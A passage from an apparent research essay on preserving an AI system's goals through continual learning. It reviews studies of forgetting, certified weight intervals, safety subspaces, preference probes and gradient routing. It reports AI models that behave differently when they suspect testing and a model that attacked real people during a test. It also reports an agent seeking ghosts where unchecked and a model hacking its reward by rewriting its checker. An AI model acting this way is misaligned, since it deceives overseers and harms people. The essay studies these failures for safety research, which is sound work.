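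Some comparisons on image tasks favour matching outputs over restraining weights. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) taught a network five pairs of image classes in turn and told it at test time which pair to choose between. Its final average accuracy was 93.0 per cent with distillation, which matches outputs, and 67.3 per cent with elastic weight consolidation, which restrains weights. A network trained on everything at once reached 93.1 per cent. Distillation's advantage depended on the network being told the pair, because when it had to choose among all ten classes, its accuracy with distillation was only 13.9 per cent and no other sequential method reached 20.

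### Stable behaviour with a changing internal code

If a network can keep its behaviour while its weights change, its internal activity may change as well. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured this change in image networks trained on 20 tasks in a row, each with five new kinds of picture to tell apart. After every task, they showed the networks the same held-out pictures from the first task and recorded the activity in each layer. They compared replay, distillation, elastic weight consolidation and training with no protection against forgetting, using ten networks for each.

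Without protection, the networks learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay, with 300 stored pictures per class, gave the best retention and let the networks keep learning. Yet the activity each picture produced moved further from the original with successive tasks, faster in the later layers than in the early ones. But pictures of the same class still clustered together, and the pattern of similarities between pictures was much more stable than the activity for any single picture. Distillation gave intermediate results. Elastic weight consolidation, with a very strong penalty, nearly froze the internal activity, but the networks learned later tasks poorly.

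Si and Qin then trained recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, on 18 short tasks such as responding towards a stimulus or away from it. With 300 stored trials per task, accuracy on tasks already learned was almost always at least 0.95. The few exceptions were temporary, for instance when a network had just learned to respond away from a stimulus and had to respond towards it again.

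The network's internal code changed a lot over the same period. Si and Qin compared the activity across a whole trial in versions of the network saved after different tasks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation fell steadily as more tasks separated the versions, reaching 0.59 at the greatest separation. It was slightly higher for the units' average activity, at about 0.63, but fell to about 0.43 for the timing of individual units' activity. This is representational drift, which neuroscientists also observe in animals.

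In the image networks, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay that kept the first task's activity in two of the later stages close to its original values. Stronger penalties reduced the drift in activity. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the networks did worse on new tasks. Treating a change in internal activity as a sign of goal drift will therefore produce false alarms in networks that are working well, and suppressing the change may make them worse at learning.

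These comparisons don't rank the methods. Si and Qin point out that they did not match the methods for retention of old tasks, learning of new ones or total movement of the weights. They treat their version of elastic weight consolidation as an example of near-freezing, not as a fair competitor. In the recurrent networks, both it and distillation were too unreliable for a useful comparison. There may also be a more efficient way to anchor the activity. None of this affects the main finding, which is that old skills survived a large change in the internal code in both kinds of network. But those skills were sorting pictures and responding to stimuli, and a goal might behave differently.

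### Filtering the training examples

Experiments on language models come somewhat closer to measuring values, although they too mostly measure refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in succession, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They tried to preserve the models' behaviour by leaving out the training examples most likely to damage it.

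For each example, the program measures the size of the gradient, which is how strongly the example pushes on all the weights combined. A large gradient usually means the model's current answer is far from the one in the example. The program discards examples with unusually high or low error, then keeps about a fifth of each batch, choosing the examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages of training.

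| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on divergence from the aligned copy | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions of change for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

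The penalty on divergence barely helped, which is a problem for this view because the method is the most direct attempt to hold behaviour constant. The choice of inputs may explain the result. If the program compares the model with its aligned copy only on mathematics problems and medical questions, the penalty does not discourage a change in how the model answers a request for malware.

Selecting examples worked best on all three models, with little or no loss of ability. Qwen2.5 averaged 60.9 per cent on the new tasks, against 59.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama averaged 46.4, against 46.5. But the method only slowed the change in behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, just 2.1 per cent of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5. The success rates also varied widely from one stage of training to the next, so small differences between methods mean little.

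Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were often harmless questions with very short answers, which clashed with the model's tendency to reply at length. Training on them moved the model's outputs back towards those of the base model. Capping the size of each step helped much less, with a rate of 31.2 per cent on Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples matters as well as the size of the steps.

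The drawback of such a filter for a system that must learn for years is that it removes the examples that most contradict what the system already does, and some of those will be the ones most worth learning from. Keeping only the examples with the smallest gradients made the three models even safer, but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### Limits within which the old outputs provably hold

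Replay and penalties make forgetting less likely but don't rule it out. Wołczyk and colleagues instead restrict each weight to an interval and calculate the lowest and highest outputs the network could produce with any weights inside those intervals.

If each weight in the original two-unit network can move by up to 0.01 either way, then for an input of 1 the first unit contributes between 0.99 × 1.99 and 1.01 × 2.01, or 1.970 and 2.030. The second contributes between −1.535 and −1.465. The output must therefore lie between 0.435 and 0.565, which is always positive, so the robot will approach an input of 1 whatever else the network learns, provided that no weight leaves its interval. If the weights can move by 0.1, the output can be anywhere from −0.15 to 1.15, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to approach.

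Unlike a simple tolerance on the weights, the intervals provide a proof about the network's behaviour on chosen inputs. An operator could store the limits, hash them, and check a learning network by confirming that every weight is still between its limits. This takes little more work than a checksum. However, a network that fails the check may still be fine, for example if someone has swapped the two units.

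After each task, Wołczyk's team shrinks the intervals until even the worst network inside them would reach a chosen accuracy. In one run on pictures of clothing, the network scored 95.3 per cent on its first task. The team required 95 per cent of that, so accuracy on the training pictures could never fall below about 90.5 per cent. Each new set of intervals has to fit inside the last, so the room for learning can only shrink. In the team's longest test, the network was still learning after 20 tasks. But on the five pairs of image classes, it averaged only 72.6 per cent. Distillation, which offers no such guarantee, scored much higher.

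Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest safe region before any new training begins. The operator can then train on any data by any method, moving each weight back to its limit whenever a step takes it outside. They also allow for the difference between the cases tested and other cases of the same kind. If the worst-case error rate on N test cases is e, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most

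e + √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

At 99 per cent confidence, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 test cases and 15 for 100. The formula assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the network will later handle, so its guarantee does not apply if that source changes.

Deep networks are harder to certify. The calculation allows for the worst case in every layer at once, even when those worst cases can't occur together, so the bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. To keep the guarantee, the limits on the early layers may have to be so tight that those layers are, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe them, effectively frozen. The method can then end up close to the freezing it was meant to replace. In their tests with language models, on tasks such as detecting hate speech, they certified only a single layer trained on top of a frozen model.

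The guarantee is strongest when someone can list every case that matters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a target without stepping into a hole. The researchers listed every square from which some move could lead into a hole, then found intervals for the weights within which the network's preferred move is safe on all of them.

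Their test requires the safe moves at each square to have more than m/(m + 1) of the probability in total, where m is the number of safe moves. With three safe moves and one unsafe move, the safe moves need more than 75 per cent. The most likely safe move then has more than 25 per cent and the unsafe move has less, so the network's most likely move is safe.

The team then trained the networks on a second lake with holes in different places and tested them on both.

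| Training on the second lake | Dangerous squares handled safely, first lake | Safe runs, first lake | Success, second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Within certified intervals | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unrestricted networks chose correctly on most dangerous squares but still failed nine runs out of ten, because one bad choice on the usual route is enough to fail a run. On larger grids, the certified networks stayed perfectly safe on the old lake but did slightly worse on the new one. The method requires a finite list of situations and a rule that labels the unsafe moves in each, and nobody could write such a list for a goal like looking after people's welfare.

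*InTAct* (2025) bounds how far the network's output can change anywhere in the range of internal activity that old examples produced, rather than only for separate cases. Outside that range, the bound weakens with distance, so the network is freer to learn about unfamiliar things but its behaviour there is less certain.

### What perfect retention would require

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need to never forget, whatever tasks came next. For each task, some set of weight settings meets a chosen standard of performance. A learner that never forgets must always keep its weights in the overlap of the sets for all its tasks so far.

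A network with a single weight shows the difficulty. Task A requires a weight between 2 and 6, and task B requires one between 4 and 9. Any weight from 4 to 6 works for both, and training stops at 4.5. Task C is then added, which requires a weight between 5.5 and 8. A learner that stores the range from 4 to 6 can move to 5.7 and do all three tasks. If it stores only its current weight, it cannot determine whether 5.7 still works for A and B.

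Knoblauch and colleagues prove a general version of this. Weight settings are interchangeable if they do equally well on every possible task. If future tasks could narrow the choice to any one group of interchangeable settings, the learner has to retain at least one member of every group that is still acceptable. They call this perfect memory. In their view, it explains why replay tends to do better than penalties on the weights. Stored examples are an approximate record of the old tasks, whereas a penalty relies on a usually wrong assumption about where the sets of acceptable settings for different tasks overlap.

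They also prove that the problem is NP-hard when the sets can be arbitrary polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Their example is a linear model whose errors must stay below a limit. This example is less convincing than it looks, because if the learner stores the flat sides as explicit inequalities, linear programming, a standard technique, finds a common point efficiently. The claim of hardness is more plausible for neural networks, whose sets have far more irregular shapes. Wołczyk's intervals avoid the difficulty by keeping only a box-shaped part of each set. It is easy to find where boxes overlap, but the learner loses every good setting outside them.

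Both theorems concern a learner that must keep everything it has learned and knows nothing about what comes next. Preserving a goal requires less, because the goal is one old task and the system can forget the others, so the record doesn't have to grow. Exact storage can indefinitely preserve the original network and the cases that define the goal. The remaining difficulty is finding weights that satisfy the goal and do the next job well, and for some jobs such weights may not exist.

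### Cases that nobody sampled

The main objection to this view is that it protects behaviour only on the cases someone has chosen for replay, comparison with a reference copy or certification. The cases that matter for a goal include some that nobody has yet met. The two-unit network that learned to approach −1 agrees with the original on every positive input, so even a million tests with positive inputs would show no difference. In that example the difference was a useful lesson, but it could just as well have been a change of goal.

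Random testing can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If the tests resemble the cases the system will meet in use, then after 30,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases. An agent that makes a million decisions might still fail nearly 100 times.

A capable model may notice when test inputs differ from those it meets in use. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its testers will see conduct that its users won't, and a penalty on changes in behaviour, computed on test-like inputs, may preserve only the good conduct in tests. Monitoring the model in use could catch the difference, but that seems to be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

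More encouragingly, some experiments show that protection can extend beyond the cases used to provide it. In Si and Qin's tests, replay also preserved accuracy on pictures and trials that were not among the stored examples. Bach's team trained on no harmful requests, yet only 5.0 per cent of the attacks in HarmBench, a varied test, succeeded against their Llama model, compared with 27.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But both results concern new examples of familiar kinds, which are a much easier test than unfamiliar situations.

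Some test results remain useful even when a model suspects that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident during an AISI cybersecurity test in which the language model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

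That is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it doesn't make a pass more reassuring. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions also means that the cases an operator holds constant have to include actions as well as questions, because a system could keep giving the right answers about harm while its conduct changed.

Operators can draw some of those cases from ordinary work by saving the inputs a deployed system receives, running the reference copy on them, and comparing the outputs. This avoids artificial-looking tests. However, the deployed system has learned things the copy hasn't, so some of the disagreements will be improvements, and someone has to decide which.

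## Whether trained networks have a separable goal-carrying part

Of the four views, only the freezing view requires an ordinary network to have goal-relevant weights that someone can tell apart from the rest. How promising it is therefore depends on whether ordinary training produces such weights.

### A search for a safety subspace

Methods such as Safe LoRA assume that safety training moves a network's weights in identifiable directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested that assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025), using five open models, three from the Qwen-2.5 series and two from the Llama family. Like Yang and colleagues, they started from the difference between each model's aligned and base weights, which they call the alignment update. For each layer, this update is a matrix, or table of numbers, which singular value decomposition splits into simple patterns ranked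 by how much of the total change they account for. Suppose a tiny layer's update has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The largest pattern is the 3 in the first row, and the next is the 1 in the second. If we keep only the largest pattern, the candidate safety subspace consists of all changes to the first row. If further training then changes the layer by a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (5, 1), the part inside the subspace has rows (2, 4) and (0, 0), and the part outside has rows (0, 0) and (5, 1).

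In a real layer, each pattern involves many rows at once, so the split needs a projection. If the columns of a matrix Uₖ are the k highest-ranked directions, a later update Δ divides into

inside = UₖUₖᵀΔ

outside = Δ − UₖUₖᵀΔ

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models, divided the updates this way, and added only one part back. Any subspace of the same size would contain some of an update, so they ran two controls. One used k directions picked at random from the alignment update's list, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix.

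They first trained one copy of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. An automatic judge rated the second copy's answers to new harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows what happened when they kept only the part of each update that lay inside half of the available directions, either the top half of the alignment list or a random half.

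| Measure and model | Before training | Top half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% | 55% | 53% | 61% |
| Mathematics: Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% | 65% | 64% | 72% |
| Mathematics: Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 74% | 81% |
| Mathematics: Llama-3.2 1B | 13% | 25% | 23% | 36% |
| Mathematics: Llama-2 7B | 20% | 26% | 25% | 30% |
| Harmfulness: Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
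| Harmfulness: Qwen-2.5 3B | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Harmfulness: Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Harmfulness: Llama-3.2 1B | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Harmfulness: Llama-2 7B | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |

Subspaces of the same size captured about the same share of an update, however Ponkshe and colleagues chose them. But the top alignment directions had more effect for their size, both in harmful training and in training on mathematics. The researchers conclude that these are simply directions in which the network learns easily, whatever it is learning.

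The paper describes the boost to useful and harmful learning as equal, which seems a little too strong. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter of the directions produced 36 per cent of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for a random quarter. For the gain in mathematics, the shares were 40 and 30 per cent. The top directions may therefore have some special connection with safety in that model, although the full gain in mathematics was only ten points and the shares are rough.

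A practical defence has to remove the harm from an update that also teaches something useful. To test this, the team trained the models on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the total, and then removed the top alignment directions from the result. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together, and the mathematics scores fell faster than when the team removed random directions.

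Keeping only part of an update reduced both the gain in mathematics and the added harm. In Qwen-2.5 3B, the whole mixed update raised mathematics accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. The part inside the top half of the alignment directions gave 65 per cent and 1.69, and the part inside a random half gave 64 per cent and 1.62. The trade was better in Llama-3.2 1B, where the top half kept half of the mathematics gain and about a third of the added harm, though a random half did nearly as well.

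The team also considered whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. Safety training and harmful training have opposite effects on a model's safety, so if both worked through a dedicated subspace, their updates should share it. The researchers measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates on a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (one set contains the other). Some overlap occurs by chance. Two random subspaces with 100 and 200 dimensions in a 1,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.2.

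Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. The same team also found no distinct safety region in the models' internal activity. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with ordinary mathematics prompts.

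### What the negative result rules out

These experiments are good evidence against the specific idea that the largest linear directions of an alignment update form a compartment for safety. They also make it less surprising that defences built on such directions give mixed results. Ponkshe and colleagues checked that the models' general knowledge stayed steady and that they had not begun refusing harmless requests, so neither a change in knowledge nor excessive refusal explains the pattern.

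An alignment update reflects more than safety, so the team repeated the tests on models they had trained specifically for safety, and got similar results. But those models had less safety to find, because the training lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the published aligned version scored 1.74.

The method ranks directions by how far the weights moved, so it can miss small movements that matter a great deal. It would also miss anything nonlinear, such as a unit that affects refusals only when another unit is active. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear subspaces.

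The study also does not rule out a sparse set of important units. Li and Kim could remove most refusals by deleting just over 1 per cent of a model's units, but deletion tests which parts the present behaviour needs, whereas Ponkshe's team tested which changes can alter the behaviour. A behaviour may depend on a few units and still be altered by changes elsewhere. The findings from Ponkshe's team are more worrying for someone who wants to freeze a goal, because later learning can make any change that remains possible.

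Other researchers have found single directions in a model's internal activity that switch refusal on or off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those results but argue that they show control over one fixed version of a model. The results don't establish that the same direction would keep its role after more training, as it would have to for a goal to last.

### Refusal as a stand-in for a goal

All of this concerns refusals, which are one kind of response to one kind of request. A model might refuse because it acts to avoid harm, or because a certain style of request triggers a stock reply.

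Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, cite evidence that language models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, training could weaken the refusal while leaving the judgement of harm intact, or the reverse. Their own experiments support this. They found a direction in the model Gemma-3-27B that tracks how much the model favours a task, and when they added it to the model's activity, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 per cent. At the same strength, the model also sometimes turned down harmless work as beneath it, so the direction did more than switch refusals off.

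The refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a goal has changed. Using refusal as a proxy could also lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how separable goals are. Refusal may be unusually easy to locate, as Li and Kim's account implies. But a goal that affects nearly every decision might have a more consistent internal form than a habit that appears only with harmful requests, so the failure to find a safety subspace doesn't settle whether goals have a separable part.

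### A maze network with a movable target

The easiest place to start looking directly for goals is a system with an obvious one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway.

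The network's choice of target depended partly on the maze. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Even this small network, with a single reward, had at least two goals that controlled its behaviour in different circumstances.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values. The team looked through them and found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To test this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced those channels' activity with their activity from a second maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.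 The channels therefore mostly carried the position of the cheese, but also carried some other information.

The researchers could also redirect the network by raising just one of its 32,768 values at that stage, which often sent it towards the matching spot in the maze. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the chosen square, which makes long and short paths comparable. In small mazes with no cheese, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

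Mini and colleagues describe the goal as redundant and distributed, so freezing the 11 channels would leave the unidentified parts free to change. The channels also may not hold a goal at all. An edit that makes the network act as if the cheese were elsewhere changes its information about the cheese, much as a false address misdirects a delivery driver who still wants to deliver the parcel. What makes the network seek cheese must include the later weights that turn a marked position into movement, and the experiment didn't isolate those.

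The evidence from a language model is less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal square. The agent's internal activity contained a rough map of where it and the goal were, but in a nonlinear form that a search for linear directions could miss. When the agent reasoned before acting, the activity shifted from representing the map towards representing the next move. According to the paper, there is still no established way to work out what goals such an agent has.

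### Reading preferences from language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that large language models have coherent value systems, and that these become stronger in larger models. The method is to offer a model many pairs of options, then give each option a score, called its utility, so that the scores best account for the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues used this method to look inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included coding, mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. After fitting the utilities, they trained a linear probe to predict them:

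predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the model's internal activity after it reads a task, and w is a list of the probe's weights. The probe's predictions for unseen tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They were nearly as good on topics left out of the probe's training.

The team then used w to steer Gemma, adding it while the model read one task and subtracting it while the model read the other. As the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, Gemma's chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, and it concerns choices in general instead of refusals. But similar steering did not work on Qwen.

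This direction seems to record how favourable something is to whatever character the model is playing, which is a problem for treating it as the goal-carrying part that the freezing view depends on. In Gemma, with no special instructions, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matching harmless ones. With the same weights and the same probe, it scored them 1.15 points above when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

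Freezing the weights that produce this direction might preserve the model's way of representing "good" while the things it represents as good change. In one test, a probe trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B still worked on versions that other researchers had fine-tuned into characters with different preferences. The probe predicted those new preferences better than the original model's preferences did.

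However, probes trained on Qwen's ordinary assistant failed on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and probes trained on the sadist failed on the assistant. Gilg and colleagues also found several directions at right angles to one another that all predicted preferences, so they don't claim to have found the only one. As in the maze network, the relevant information appears in more than one place.

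Two other recent papers give a further reason for caution about studies that only read a model's activity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that best detect a concept steer behaviour rather weakly. The paper compares them with the simplest alternative, the difference between the average activity with the concept and without it. The best probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with that difference, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe directions before causing the same side effects, but multiplying the two factors still gives a predicted effect at most about 70 per cent as strong as steering along the difference.

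*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests models on conflicting instructions. The direction with the clearest linear separation scored only 0.156 for successful steering, compared with 0.530 for the best result in the same tests, and it caused unwanted refusals and repetition. Someone who chose which weights to freeze by the clearest signal could easily protect a part that correlates with a preference but does little to produce it.

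### Building the separation during training

If ordinary training doesn't separate a goal from everything else, a different kind of training might. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each change by a mask:

change to weight i from example z = mᵢ(z) × ordinary change

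With a mask of 1, the weight learns normally from an example, and with a mask of 0, the example doesn't change it. In the two-unit network, a developer could let examples with positive inputs change only w₁ and a₁, and examples with negative inputs change only w₂ and a₂. This is a hard freeze in which the frozen weights can differ from one example to the next. Both units still contribute to the output throughout.

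Cloud and colleagues tried this on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to seek diamonds and avoid ghosts, but in some episodes the training program couldn't check which one it had reached. The agent could tell which squares the program could check. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when the program could check and to go to nearby ghosts when the program couldn't.

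The team gave the agent in the routed version two sub-networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the program saw the agent reach a diamond or a ghost, only the matching sub-network learned from the episode. The whole network learned from episodes that the program couldn't check. After training, the team switched off the ghost sub-network, and the agent headed for diamonds even where the program couldn't check. With 5 per cent of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the alternatives with six times as many.

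This is fairly close to separating two goals, but each sub-network received the whole state of the grid and learned its own way of getting around it. So the experiment separated two complete behaviours, each with its own skills, while a system that keeps learning would need its goal to be separate from its skills. Cloud and colleagues also warn that the setting is very simple, that the results depend heavily on the choice of masks, and that a network may not behave coherently after losing a part.

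Researchers have measured more carefully how well knowledge can be separated. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of it for Spanish. They labelled only some of the Spanish stories, to imitate the mistakes of a real labelling system, and deleted the reserved part after training. In one run, the model saw 144 million words and word pieces of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so roughly 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network.

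Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. Cloud's team had suggested an explanation they called absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the reserved part, the network uses those features for unlabelled examples too, so most of what it learns from them also goes into that part. Shilov and colleagues found that the sizes of the gradients supported this explanation.

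They also confined knowledge of biology to a reserved part of a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that part, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn the subject, as many as a model that had never seen the articles on biology or neighbouring fields. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed needed only 50 steps. Confining the knowledge took about 5 or 6 per cent more computation for the same general performance.

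Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, putting several kinds of sensitive knowledge into modules that a developer can switch on and off. Anthropic, which collaborated on the project, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

Under the freezing view, knowledge should stay free to change, so a test on behaviour is more relevant. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it had to answer in code. The model could cheat by replacing the code that checked its answer with code that always approved it, by removing a rule from the check, or by solving an easier puzzle. An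 automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

When the team penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way but learned to remove the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts. For the routed version, they froze the original network and added two sets of new units. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the first set, while training on other attempts could change both. They also trained the version they meant to deploy, which had the first set switched off, on separate coding problems.

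Before the team removed the first set of units, the model replaced the check in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards, it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the team repeated the procedure without routing, so that both sets learned from everything, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after losing the same units. The improvement therefore came from controlling what each set learned from, and it extended to kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

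This is the best evidence so far that training can put a tendency, and not just a body of facts, in a chosen part of a network. But all of these experiments confine something unwanted so that a developer can delete it. Preserving a goal is harder in one respect, because the part that carries it must keep directing the network while the rest goes on learning. Deleting a part shows that the network needs it for some behaviour, but doesn't test this. Absorption may not help much, because it relies on the chosen part continuing to learn. Once a developer freezes that part, the network has to store anything new it learns about the goal elsewhere.

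### An experiment that would settle the question

A more decisive test would be to move a goal from one network to another. Researchers could start with two identical copies of a network, so that their weights correspond, and train them to the same level of skill at different goals, such as collecting red objects and collecting blue ones. They would then look for the smallest set of weights that, when copied from the first network into the second, makes the second collect red objects as well as it used to collect blue ones.

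The test situations should differ from those used in the search, and they should include choices in which pursuing the goal is inconvenient or means giving up a new source of reward. Controls could include copying the same number of random weights and copying weights that matter for skill but not for the choice of colour. It would also help to repeat the whole test after both agents had learned several new tasks, since the set of weights that carries the goal might change as they learn.

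Running the experiment on both ordinary networks and networks trained with gradient routing would show which version of the freezing view is worth pursuing. If a small transplant worked in ordinary networks, developers could look for the goal in existing models. If it worked only with routing, they would have to plan the separation before training. If moving the goal required transplanting most of the weights, freezing the goal would also freeze most of the weights the system could use to learn.

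## Whether a frozen part keeps its function while the rest learns

Suppose the transplant experiment succeeded, and researchers found a small set of weights that carries a network's goal, froze it and recorded its hash. After years of learning, the hash still matches, so the frozen part turns any given input into the same output as on the first day. But the system's behavior also depends on the inputs that part receives and how the rest of the network uses its output, and learning can change both.

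### When the inputs shift

The simplest frozen part is a readout, a fixed set of weights that turns internal activity into one number. Suppose a network represents each request by two features, a for the harm it would do and b for the time it would take. A frozen readout with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 × a + 0 × b, which equals a.

Later learning rotates the features by 60 degrees, so the first value becomes 0.5a − 0.87b. The readout still takes the first value. A quick, harmful request (a = 1, b = 0) therefore scores 0.5 instead of 1. A slow, harmful one (a = 1, b = 1) scores −0.37, which is lower than the score of 0 for a quick, harmless request.

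The network has lost no information, because a readout with weights (0.5, 0.87) would recover *a* exactly. Any part that is still learning can adjust its weights in this way, which is how Si and Qin's networks kept their skills while their internal representations drifted. The frozen readout can't adjust, and LeCun's fixed cost module has the same weakness because it depends on a perception module that keeps learning.

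Neuroscientists have measured how quickly this can happen in a brain. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed recordings from mice that had learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. Although the mice performed steadily, 60 per cent of the neurons in their posterior parietal cortex that were strongly tuned to one place in the maze changed their tuning within two weeks.

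The team fitted a decoder, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that estimates the mouse's position in a maze 4.5 metres long. When the decoder was fitted and tested on the same day, its average error was 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for chance. The error grew with the number of days between fitting and testing. The team also fitted a single decoder to data from all the days, which spanned one to two weeks. It worked throughout, but was consistently slightly less accurate than decoders fitted to each day.

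That is better than would be expected if the drift were random. The drift aligned more closely with directions in which the neurons' activity already varied from trial to trial than with directions that encode position. Some of the drift did affect the directions that encode position, though, and Rule and colleagues expect drift to replace the code entirely over months.

The team fitted the multi-day decoder using activity from the later days, and an operator who freezes a readout today to preserve a goal doesn't have that data. Choosing the most dependable neurons wouldn't have helped much either, because no more than 1 per cent of neurons stayed in the most informative tenth on every day.

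A readout that is allowed to change needs only modest adjustments. When the team let the weights change by about 12 to 25 per cent between sessions, accuracy came close to that of decoders refitted each day. A simple learning rule that corrected the weights after each error matched the multi-day decoder with changes of about 10 per cent a day. On simulated data with random drift, the same rule needed changes of 93 per cent a day. These figures come from samples of 100 to 200 neurons. When the team pooled 1,238 neurons from several mice, the required change fell below 4 per cent a day.

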